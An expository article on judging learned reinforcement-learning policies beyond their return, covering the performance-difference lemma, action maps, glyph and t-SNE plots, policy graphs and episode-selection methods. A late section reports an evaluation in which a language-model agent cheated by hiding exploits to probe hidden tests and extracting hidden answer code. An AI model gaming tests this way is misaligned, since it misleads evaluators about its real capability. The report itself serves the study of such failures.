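# Judging whether a learned decision policy is sound, beyond the return it achieves

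## What a policy's return measures and what it leaves out

A learned policy is a rule, developed through training, that chooses an action in each situation. Most such rules come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its rule to collect more reward. Researchers have trained policies to play backgammon and Go, to make simulated robots walk, and to propose treatments for hospital patients. The usual score is the return, the sum of the rewards that the policy collects. This single number is also what training tries to increase.

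A policy can achieve a high return and still act senselessly in rare situations, rely on the wrong cues, or fail under slight noise. People who have to approve a policy before it goes into use therefore also plot its actions, compare them with theory, estimate which inputs matter, alter the task, add noise, and search for failures. How much these checks can add depends on what the return already measures.

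### A decision problem in miniature

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action), a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

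In an invented example, a robotic arm sorts items on a belt at a scrap yard. The state is the kind of item on the belt, either ordinary scrap or a lithium battery. The arm can shred the item or put it in a bin. Shredding scrap earns a reward of 5, and binning it earns 4 because somebody has to handle it again. Binning a battery earns 5, and shredding one starts a fire and earns −45. Each item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a battery, regardless of what the arm did with the previous item. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

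A policy, written π, gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Suppose training has produced a policy that shreds everything. A real arm would receive only a camera image of the state, which may be blurred or may miss what lies underneath. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls the partial information an agent receives when it can't see its full state an observation. In the arithmetic that follows, the arm knows which item it has.

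One run of the policy is an episode, and its return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 5 at every step, continued indefinitely, adds up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. Because episodes vary by chance, "the policy's return" means the average over episodes. The textbook section *Evaluating RL Algorithms* points out that the common plot of cumulative reward shows the undiscounted total, while the algorithms optimise the discounted one. It recommends using the criterion that suits the task for both optimisation and plotting.

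Two further functions break the return down by state. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following π from state s onward. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action a in s, even if π would have chosen differently, and following π afterwards. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the highest values that any policy could reach. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves that a single deterministic policy attains $V^*$ from every state. So a battery has a best action (or several, if they tie) even if batteries hardly ever arrive, and an evaluator can judge a policy state by state without considering how common each state is.

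For the sorting arm, the best policy receives a reward of 5 at every step, so $V^*$ is 500 in both states. Shredding one battery and acting optimally afterwards is worth −45 + 0.99 × 500 = 450, so the gap between the best action and the one taken, $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, is 50. Putting one piece of scrap in the bin has a gap of 1. The gap also includes delayed losses. If the fire did no damage but stopped the belt for ten steps, the action would be worth 0.99¹⁰ × 500, or about 452, and the gap would be about 48.

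### The performance-difference identity

The remaining ingredient is state visitation, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t = s)$$

The shares sum to 1 over all states. In the scrap yard every item has the same chance of being a battery, so the visitation of the battery state is simply 0.0001. Writing J for the return averaged over starting states, the loss from using π instead of the optimal policy is

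$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s)\,\bigl[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\bigr]$$

Here π(s) is the action the learned policy takes in state s. If the policy randomises, $Q^*(s,\pi(s))$ is the average of $Q^*$ over its actions, weighted by their probabilities. The bracket is the gap, the return lost by one such choice if every later choice were optimal. The visitation weights each gap by how often the policy visits the state, and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in the example, converts the average per step into a discounted total over all future steps.

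This is a special case of the performance-difference lemma, which *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves for any two policies and any distribution of starting states. That paper multiplies all values by 1 − γ, but the formula looks the same for ordinary returns, as *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) states it. The idea may be much older, since *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work of 1960. The 2026 paper's version is for tasks of fixed length and uses a sum over steps in place of the discount factor.

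Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, explains the lemma as a series of single deviations from the optimal policy. If the learned policy chooses the first action and the optimal policy chooses the rest, the return falls by the gap in the first state. If the learned policy also chooses the second action, the return falls again by the gap in the state reached, discounted by one step. Continuing this way forever replaces the optimal policy entirely with the learned one.

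By definition, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step t. If we subtract it from $V^*(s_t)$, multiply by $\gamma^t$ and sum over an episode of the learned policy, each term $\gamma^{t+1}V^*(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign. These terms cancel, leaving $V^*(s_0)$ minus the discounted rewards, which is the optimal return minus the achieved return. Grouping the terms by state instead of by time gives the visitation weights.

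### Why a grave error can cost almost nothing

The arm that shreds everything makes its only mistake on batteries. This lowers its return by 100 × 0.0001 × 50 = 0.5, from an optimal return of 500. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses visitation frequencies without the factor 1 − γ, which perhaps makes the result easier to picture: the expected discounted number of batteries is 0.01, and the arm loses 50 on each. Testing may not reveal even this small loss, because a trial of 10,000 items has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no battery, and the measured score is then perfect.

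If the same policy runs the arm in a yard that takes household electronics, where one item in a hundred is a battery, visitation rises to 0.01 and the loss to 100 × 0.01 × 50 = 50, a tenth of the return. The gap stays at exactly 50 because the next item never depends on the last action. In most tasks, a change of conditions would also shift $V^*$ and $Q^*$, so losses should not be expected to rise in proportion to visitation.

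A second policy bins every battery but also bins one in 200 pieces of scrap at random, with a gap of 1 each time.

| Policy | Return, 1 battery in 10,000 items | Return, 1 battery in 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Shreds everything | 499.5 | 450 |
| Bins all batteries and 1 scrap item in 200 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

In the first yard, the two policies have the same return to one decimal place, although one is slightly wasteful and the other sets fire to the shredder whenever it can. An evaluator who sees only the left-hand column has no reason to prefer either policy.

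The loss of 0.5 out of 500 is only a tenth of one per cent, but this is little reassurance because the percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. In a University of Washington problem set on reinforcement learning, students show that adding a constant c to every reward shifts $V^*$ by c/(1 − γ) in every state and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Subtracting 4.99 from every reward in the scrap yard lowers the best possible return from 500 to 1. The arm behaves as before and still loses 0.5, which is now half of the optimum.

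Errors are also more likely in rare states than elsewhere, because training applies the same weighting. Many algorithms follow the gradient of the return, which weights the correction at each state by how often the policy visits that state. Kakade and Langford's main criticism of such methods is that the return is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", although a near-optimal policy may need those improvements. In their two-state example, learning in one state reduces visits to the other, which slows learning there. The share of time spent in the neglected state falls from 0.2 to as little as one in ten million, while the average reward plateaus.

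The identity is more useful for explaining the loss than for measuring it, because nobody knows $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for a task worth learning. An evaluator can estimate the learned policy's own values, and the lemma also holds with the two policies exchanged. The loss then equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, of the optimal policy's actions. But this average is over the states that the optimal policy visits, and the learned policy may never reach them. Kakade and Langford give the example of a row of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, its records contain no evidence that any action is better than another.

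Their remedy during training is to start episodes from a wider spread of states, and testers can do the same. If every test of the shred-everything arm begins with a battery on the belt, the measured return is about 449.5 instead of 499.5. This exposes the defect, but only because the tester thought to include batteries.

### Four questions that return does not settle

Suppose the arm also receives the weight of each item, and a policy bins batteries of 40 and 42 grams but shreds those of 41. This is a fault in the policy's decision structure, meaning how its chosen action depends on the state across all states, including those it seldom visits. If 41-gram batteries are scarce, the fault hardly changes the return. Checking whether actions vary sensibly with the state requires looking at all states together, so the natural evidence is an action map, which plots the chosen action over a grid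 of states, or a comparison with the optimal policy where its form is known from theory. Recorded episodes help less because states that are too rare to affect the return much are also rare in the recordings.

A policy can get every action right and still depend on the wrong inputs. For example, every battery in training may have had an orange wrapper, and the policy may bin anything orange. As long as the wrappers stay orange, the gap is zero in every state the arm visits, so the identity gives a loss of zero. More testing in the same yard would reveal nothing, unlike in the rare-battery case, where the loss was small but real. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a choice, can suggest that the policy relies on colour, and a test with grey batteries can confirm it. Altered tasks like this are the usual way to expose shortcuts, which are cues that stop predicting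 the right action once conditions change.

A policy that decides well under one set of conditions may decide badly when noise is added or conditions change. For example, the arm's policy might be perfect with a clean lens but mistake one battery in five for scrap when the lens is dusty. In the yard with one battery per hundred items, the loss would rise from zero to 100 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 50 = 10. The dust worsens the observations without changing the states. A return measured with the clean lens would not show this loss, because it averages over only one set of conditions. Tests that disturb the observations, actions or dynamics measure such losses directly, but only for the disturbances that the testers include.

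A low return may simply reflect a hard task, so when a policy fails, it matters whether the failure was avoidable. For example, if some toys contain sealed batteries that no camera can detect, shredding one of them has a gap of 50 when measured against a policy with access to the true state. But a policy that sees only the image can't identify these toys, and the best such policy still shreds every toy unless more than one in 51 contains a battery. A failure can also become unavoidable before it happens. A vehicle that enters a bend too fast may leave the road whatever it does next. Every action is then equally bad, so the gap is zero, and the avoidable error happened seconds earlier, when braking would still have helped. To call a failure avoidable, an evaluator needs an alternative that would have succeeded with the same information. Automated search can sometimes find one, and formal proof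 can sometimes rule out failures over a whole set of states.

Explanations of a policy can cover different things, and it is easy to miss when one doesn't address the question being asked. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: the whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or a single action in a given situation. An accurate explanation of why the arm binned one item may not show what the arm does at 41 grams. Experiments with human reviewers test whether people draw correct conclusions from these explanations. When nobody can safely run the policy, as with treatments for patients, even the return is uncertain, and evaluators have to use off-policy evaluation to estimate it from records of other people's decisions.

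All of this takes the reward as given, but the reward may omit what matters. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a travel-booking agent whose natural reward is based only on whether it booked the trip, though a designer could refine the reward to reflect the quality or price of the package. Without that refinement, an agent that books an overpriced trip with three changes of plane receives the full reward. Its gap is zero because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are defined by the same reward. Neither a longer test nor a better estimate of the return would expose the problem, so someone who knows what travellers want has to look at the bookings.

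## Displays of a policy's actions and of selected episodes

An evaluator can plot a policy's actions over many states at once or watch the policy act in individual episodes. A plot can include states that no recorded episode contains. An episode shows how one decision leads to the next, but people have time to watch only a few, so someone has to choose which ones to show.

### Action maps and action counts

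To draw an action map, the evaluator picks two state variables, fixes the rest at chosen values, and lays a grid over the two. The evaluator then gives the policy each grid point as the current state, without running the task, and colours the point by the action the policy chooses. Each patch of one colour covers states where the policy chooses the same action, and the borders between patches show where its choice changes.

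For the scrap yard's sorting arm, the axes might be a battery's weight and the colour of its wrapper, from grey to orange. If the policy goes by the wrapper, the map would have a border at some shade of orange, the same for every weight. If the policy shreds 41-gram batteries and bins the rest, the map would have a thin stripe of "shred" at 41 grams. But with grid points at 40, 42 and 44 grams, the stripe falls between two columns and the map shows "bin" everywhere. A finer grid would show this stripe but could still miss a thinner one.

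An action map that holds some state variables fixed can leave out most of a policy's decisions. In *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, Groß, Klauck and colleagues draw maps for a benchmark in which a car on a grid has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. The state has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates. At each step the policy either keeps the car's velocity or accelerates by one unit in one of eight directions, and the acceleration sometimes fails because the road is slippery. With the velocity fixed, the action map is a picture of the track with a mark in every free cell. The largest track has 606 free cells and the tool covers up to 121 velocities, so a map for a car at rest shows 606 of 73,326 states, less than one per cent. The other 120 maps show the decisions made while the car is moving, when a crash is harder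 to avoid.

The maps are quick to compute. The tool evaluated ten policies on all of these states, about 733,000 evaluations, in 3.2 seconds. A person's attention is the main limit, so the tool lets the user pick a region known to be difficult, such as a sharp corner, and display several velocities there as small marks inside each cell.

A map also gives every state the same area, regardless of how often the policy visits it or how much an error there would reduce the return. A large patch of bad actions may therefore matter less than a single bad cell, if the car never enters the patch but passes through the cell in every episode.

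An even simpler display is a bar chart of the share of steps on which the policy took each action. PolicyExplainer, one of the interactive tools that Saulières describes, includes such a chart. An action with no bar is worth investigating. Otherwise the chart is of little use, because it omits the states in which the policy took each action. If one item in 10,000 is a battery, an arm that bins every battery and shreds all scrap bins the same share of items, on average, as an arm that shreds every battery and bins one piece of scrap in 9,999 at random.

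### Glyph plots for several policies at once

An action map shows only the action the policy chooses, so a narrow preference looks the same as a clear one. Groß and colleagues trained their policies with Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates each action's Q-value and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. They display these estimates with glyphs, small symbols whose shape and colour represent data.

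The simplest of their glyphs is a raindrop whose tip points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. It turns into a black disc when the policy keeps its velocity. Another version combines all nine actions into one drop. The tool divides each Q-value by 100, cuts the result off at −1 and 1 to get a weight $\omega_i$, and averages the acceleration vectors $\vec a_i$ with these weights:

$$\vec d = \frac{1}{9}\sum_i \omega_i\,\vec a_i$$

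A long drop indicates a strong preference for one direction, but preferences for opposite directions cancel. At a fork where left and right are equally good, the drop shrinks to the same black disc that appears when the network rates all nine actions equally. The most detailed glyph avoids this by giving each action its own mark, with a ring in the centre for keeping the velocity and eight spikes around it for the other actions. A spike points outwards if its action's Q-value is positive and inwards if it is negative.

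The cut-off also hides impossible estimates. Rewards in this task lie between −100 and 100, and true Q-values can't leave that range, yet the networks produced estimates below −1,500. After the cut, an action rated −1,500 looks the same as one rated −100. The tool offers the full range as an option.

Groß and colleagues compare the policies in an ensemble by stacking their glyphs above each cell, one layer per policy. The policies can differ in training stage, discount factor or random seed (the number that determines the chance events in training). On one track, they compared the policy at the end of training with a copy saved after 70 per cent of the episodes. In several cells the earlier policy steered towards the goal and the later one stood still, so they recommend the earlier one. Because the comparison covers only a car at rest, it is a good reason to run both policies from those cells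 but weak evidence for preferring one of them everywhere.

Another comparison shows a fault that an average score would describe poorly. On a track with several goals, one seed produced a policy that drove to the upper-left goal from everywhere, even turning back past nearer goals, apparently because it had found that goal first. A different seed produced a policy that generally went to the nearest goal but stood still in some cells. The layers of a stack tend to be hard to tell apart when their colours are similar, and the spikes only suit actions that have a direction, so the sorting arm would need a different symbol.

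### Projections of a network's internal states

When the policy receives camera images, no two pixels make useful axes, so evaluators often use a t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) plot instead. The evaluator runs the policy and stores each image with the action taken and a long list of numbers recording how strongly each unit in a late layer of the network responds to the image. The t-SNE algorithm then places the images on a plane so that those with similar lists lie close together, and the evaluator colours each one by its action.

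*Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to use such plots outside Atari games. The policies it examined steered a simulated drone towards cubes by choosing "left", "forward" or "right". One policy collected almost every cube, another had trained too briefly to learn anything, and a third moved only forward and right. In the plot for the first policy, images with the same action mostly formed patches. In the plot for the second, they were scattered throughout. The plot for the third had no "left" images.

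The missing colour on its own could also mean that no cubes happened to appear on the left. Luo and colleagues therefore used a further method, class visualisation, which starts from the network and constructs an image to suit it. It solves

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \pi(a \mid s)$$

by adjusting the pixels step by step until the probability of action a is as high as possible. For the good policy, the image that triggered "left" had an obstruction on the left side. For the untrained policy, noise triggered all the actions equally. The forward-and-right-only policy responded slightly to an obstruction on the left, but "forward" still won. Luo and colleagues traced this to a learning rate that was too high: early successes with two of the actions had eliminated the third before the drone could learn its use. Lowering the rate fixed it. Since they knew from the start which policy was which, the study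 demonstrates that the pictures can display a known fault. It doesn't test whether an engineer would find an unknown one.

The patches in a t-SNE plot can mislead because of how the algorithm places points. For two points with internal responses $x_i$ and $x_j$, it computes a neighbour probability proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)$, choosing each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the plane so that a similar set of probabilities, computed from their positions there, matches the first set as closely as possible. Because the widths adapt, a tight group and a loose one can appear the same size, and the distance between two groups means little. If the user sets the number of neighbours very low, even data without any structure tends to break into clumps.

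The colours are safer evidence than the shapes because they come from the policy, not the projection. "Left" would be missing from the drone plot however the points were arranged, and a count of actions would also have revealed this. A claim that the network divides its task into distinct situations needs more support. An evaluator can repeat the projection with other settings and check what the images in a group have in common. Saulières describes a similar analysis by Zahavy and colleagues (2016), who recorded features such as the player's position in Atari games alongside the network's responses and used these features to interpret the clusters. They concluded that the network had learned to group game states in a hierarchy.

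### Policy graphs

A policy graph is a diagram of the situations a policy encounters and the transitions between them. To build one, an analyst first writes predicates, which are statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the pole is falling to the left". States in which the same predicates hold become one node. The analyst then runs the policy many times and counts how often it takes each action in each node and which node it reaches next. The graph is a kind of surrogate policy, a simpler and readable model that imitates the original. A user can look up what the policy usually does in a given node, in which nodes it tends to take a given action, and how a node differs from a similar one where the policy acts differently.

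Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, tested whether such a graph describes the policy it comes from. Their task was Cart Pole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. They started with ten predicates from earlier work, which described the cart's position and direction of motion and whether the pole was falling, recovering or upright. They recorded 2,000 runs of each trained policy to build its graph. To check a graph, they used it to control the cart, choosing the most frequent action in the current node.

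When graphs built with ten predicates were run as policies, the pole fell or the cart left the track in a large share of runs. Climent and colleagues suspected that the original policy could hold the pole at a stable tilt, which none of the predicates described. After they added two predicates for a pole that leans without falling or recovering, the graphs succeeded in 78.16 per cent of runs, against 78.65 per cent for the original policies, across 105 policies at different stages of training. A reader of the ten-predicate graph would have had no obvious reason to doubt it, so running the graph as a policy should be routine.

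The graphs closely matched the original policy's success rate, but their behavior was less similar than that suggests. They failed noticeably more often in the first 25 to 50 steps. Across runs, the cart's average movement under a graph correlated only weakly with its movement under the original policy (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match). Climent and colleagues conclude that the graphs roughly describe the general strategy and may not explain a particular run.

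Climent and colleagues found that for policies trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graphs succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs while the original policies stayed below that. They read this as evidence that the graphs generalise. But a graph always takes the most frequent action, so it removes the original policy's occasional mistakes, which are what an evaluator is looking for. In the scrap yard, a node for batteries of 35 to 45 grams might show "bin" in ten cases out of eleven. The eleventh would look like random variation even if the policy shreds every 41-gram battery. Situations that never came up in the recorded runs have no node. Climent and colleagues answered questions about them from the most similar node, which is effectively a guess about the states the evaluator knows least about.

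### Plots of the training process

*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) tracks a policy during training, because the policy can get worse even as its reward rises. One module plots the states the policy has visited. Others track its actions, the variability of its rewards, and the weights of its network along with the gradients used to update them.

The action module works on a fixed sample of states and averages the results. It turns Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, $p(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}$, and computes

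$$\text{confidence}(s) = 1 + \sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\log_{|A|} p(a \mid s)$$

where |A| is the number of actions. Confidence is 0 if all actions are equally likely and 1 if one action is certain. The module also measures how much these probabilities change from one training update to the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69.

In a Cart Pole example, confidence fell from about episode 650 while the divergence rose. The network module showed gradients close to zero in episodes 666 to 672, and the rewards became more erratic around the same time. Kalra and colleagues blame the vanishing gradients for the drop in performance. This is doubtful, because confidence began to fall about sixteen episodes earlier. An engineer can still use the plots to find which stretch of training to examine.

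Under Kalra and colleagues' formula, confidence need not approach 1 as training converges, although they argue that it should. The sorting arm's true Q-values for a piece of scrap are 500 for shredding and 499 for binning. With these exact values, confidence stays at 0.16. Multiplying every reward by ten raises it above 0.99 without changing any decision. Low confidence may therefore reflect a small difference between two acceptable actions, or merely the units of the reward. Because the module averages over its sample, a few states with senseless actions would barely change the curve.

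RLInspect plots the visited states using principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two directions in which it varies most. States that differ only in some other direction therefore overlap in the plot. Kalra and colleagues list the projection among the tool's limitations and suggest t-SNE as an alternative, but its adaptive widths would distort the plot in a different way.

In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts only 10 works that explain a whole policy through visual analysis. Five are interactive toolkits, three plot internal states and two track simple metrics. By comparison, he counts 88 works that build readable policies, 49 that make the description of the task readable, and 29 that summarise a policy through selected episodes, important states or similar means.

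### Choosing which states and episodes to watch

Summaries through episodes have to leave almost everything out. A well-known selection method, HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018), scores each state by how much depends on the choice of action there. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, give the score as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS picks the recorded states with the highest scores and shows each one in a short clip with the states just before and after it. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, makes the clips more varied.

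In the scrap yard, a piece of scrap scores 1 and a battery scores 50, so if a recording includes a battery, the evaluator sees that clip first. This is much better than watching the items in order. But the calculation assumes correct Q-values, and these come from the same training as the policy. If the arm rarely encountered a battery in training, its network may assign both actions almost the same value. The score would then be close to zero, and HIGHLIGHTS would leave out a state in which the policy has not learned how to act.

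The score also depends on the worst action, even if no sensible policy would take it. Suppose eight of the nine actions in a Racetrack state are worth 90 and one drives into a wall for −100. The spread is 190, although almost any action would do. Climent and colleagues mention an alternative by Huang and colleagues (2018), who look for states where a random action is much worse than a specific one. The same state scores only about 21 if this is measured as the best Q-value minus the average.

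Clifford and colleagues rank whole episodes instead of single states. They multiply the spread by a second factor R and average the product over the steps of an episode τ:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \bigl[\max_b Q(s,b) - \min_b Q(s,b)\bigr]\times R(s,a)$$

They tried several versions of R. One measures how far the chosen action's Q-value exceeds the average, in standard deviations. Others use the policy's decisiveness or the error in predicting the next value. They prefer $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, the value of the current state relative to that of the goal, which is meant to grow as the policy approaches its goal. They collected episodes throughout training to include both good and bad ones, and looked at the five highest-ranked episodes under each version. The tasks were Acrobot, in which a jointed arm must swing up in as few steps as possible, and LunarLander, in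 which a craft must land safely within 1,000 steps.

| Factor R | Acrobot, mean steps | LunarLander, mean reward | LunarLander, mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (spread only) | 70.0 | 116.87 | 1,000 |
| Chosen action against the average | 70.0 | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| Decisiveness | 73.2 | 121.27 | 871.0 |
| Prediction error | 70.8 | 117.37 | 1,000 |
| Value within its known range | 70.0 | 120.59 | 1,000 |
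| Value relative to the goal | 68.8 | 207.13 | 319.2 |

The differences in Acrobot are tiny. In LunarLander, the spread alone favoured craft that were still in the air when time ran out, while the preferred version selected quick, successful landings. But anyone with the recorded rewards could find the best episodes by sorting by return, and the best episodes are probably the least informative for judging whether a policy is sound. A factor that rewards closeness to the goal ranks failures lower.

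The other half of the method is more useful to an evaluator. At each state of the top episode, Clifford and colleagues force a different action from the one the policy took, then let the policy continue. Every deviation from their top Acrobot episode took longer to reach the goal. When episodes were ranked by the spread alone, some deviations from the top episode were faster, and these point to actual mistakes. A deviation that does worse is weaker evidence, because the same policy takes over afterwards, and a good alternative can look poor if the policy has never learned how to follow it up.

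*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) describes REACT, a method that creates new episodes by varying where they start. Kakade and Langford proposed a similar remedy for training, a wider spread of starting states, but REACT chooses the starts by evolutionary search. The search encodes each starting position as a string of bits and runs the policy from ten of them. It then produces new strings by flipping and recombining bits, keeps the ten strings with the highest scores, and repeats this for 40 rounds.

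The score rewards episodes that differ from those already in the set T. Its main term, global diversity, uses the average distance δ between two paths, for which every position on either path contributes its distance to the nearest position on the other:

$$D_g(\tau) = \frac{\min_{\tau'\in T}\,\delta(\tau,\tau')}{\text{largest possible distance}}$$

Two further quantities describe the episode on its own. Local diversity $D_l$ is the number of distinct positions visited, divided by the number of positions that exist. Certainty C is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. The complete score is

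$$F(\tau) = D_g(\tau) + \min_{t\in T}\,\bigl\lVert (D_l(\tau),\,C(\tau)) - (D_l(t),\,C(t)) \bigr\rVert$$

In an invented example, two straight paths cross a 9-by-9 grid, three rows apart. Their distance δ is 3 and the largest possible distance is about 11.3, so $D_g$ is 0.27. Both paths visit nine cells, so their local diversity is equal. If the policy was 90 per cent certain on one path and 60 per cent on the other, the second term adds 0.3 and the score is 0.57. Low certainty therefore raises an episode's score only if it differs from the certainty in the other episodes.

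To judge the resulting sets, Altmann and colleagues use a measure they call fidelity, a length-weighted average of how far each episode's return lies from the average size of the returns. They compared REACT with random starting positions and with a search that maximised fidelity directly. The policies moved through a grid without obstacles, through a grid with holes that end the episode, or controlled a robot arm that had to reach a target. The approximate results are comparable only within a row:

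| Policy | Random starts | Search for fidelity | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Grid with holes | 1.5 | below 0.3 | above 2 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The usual starting position gave a fidelity of zero in both grids, because a policy that always starts in the same place keeps repeating itself. On the open grid, moving the start revealed that the policy stood still from some cells, which is a real defect. Random starts did not always include one of these cells, but the grid has only 81 possible starting cells, so a tester could have tried them all. Despite its name, fidelity mainly reflects how much the returns vary, so it does not prove that a person watching the episodes would understand the policy better. On both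 grids, the search for fidelity reached lower fidelity than random starts did, which suggests that something in the set-up worked against the search.

On the fully trained robot arm, REACT did no better than random starts, because the arm behaved much the same wherever it began. Clifford and colleagues report a similar difficulty. A fully trained policy's episodes are nearly identical in quality, so ranking them reveals little. Both methods therefore work best on policies that are not yet fully trained, although evaluators mostly have to approve fully trained ones. Uniform behaviour may mean that the policy is sound or that the search varied the wrong thing. REACT varied only the starting position in these experiments, and a policy that is reliable from every position can still fail under other changes, such as a heavier load.

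### When the score depends on reading the runs

Watching episodes can also change the score, as in a recent case involving a language model that works as an agent on software tasks. Its state is the text of the task and everything that has happened so far, and its actions are the commands and messages it writes. No two variables in such a state would make a useful action map, so evaluators mostly have to read the runs.

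METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published results on 26 June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time that people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). But the model cheated in more runs than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

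METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

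The choice affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both. The 11.3-hour estimate could be wrong in either direction. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, which makes the figure too high. But the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no exploit, which would make the figure too low. METR adds that task and prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

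Unless someone examines the runs, a successful exploit looks the same as an honest solution, like the overpriced booking that earns the travel agent its full reward. Methods that rank episodes by success would even put the exploits near the top. METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

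## Comparing a learned policy with the known form of the optimal one

An action map shows what a policy does in each state, but an evaluator still needs to know what pattern to expect. For some problems, mathematicians have proved the form of the best policy without computing it. A threshold policy, for example, takes one action up to a certain state and another beyond it. In inventory control, a base-stock policy orders enough to bring stock up to a fixed level S, and orders nothing if stock is already above S. Often mathematicians can prove only that the best policy is monotone, for example that orders never rise as stock rises. An evaluator can check for these forms without knowing where the threshold or S should lie.

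### Why the best policy can have a threshold

Roy, Karandikar and colleagues (2018), in *A Structure-aware Online Learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, prove a threshold result for a model that fits a simple queue. The state i is the number of customers waiting, from 0 to N. Accepting a new customer earns a reward r and leads to state i + 1 with probability p. Refusing earns nothing and leaves the state at i with the same probability. Otherwise the queue shrinks by one under either action. Accepting is therefore at least as good as refusing when

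$$r + p\,[V(i+1) - V(i)] \ge 0$$

Here V(i) is the optimal value with i customers waiting. The proof uses the fact that V(i+1) − V(i) never increases with i, so each additional customer reduces the value at least as much as the one before. The net gain from accepting a customer, r + V(i+1) − V(i), therefore never rises as the queue grows, and once it is negative it stays negative. Suppose the reward r for accepting a customer is 5, and the expected loss from one more customer is 1, 3, 6 and 8 with 0, 1, 2 and 3 customers waiting. The best policy then accepts a customer only when fewer than two are waiting.

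Proofs of diminishing differences usually follow value iteration, which starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the one its best action would give. The starting values trivially have the property, and the proof shows that each update preserves it.

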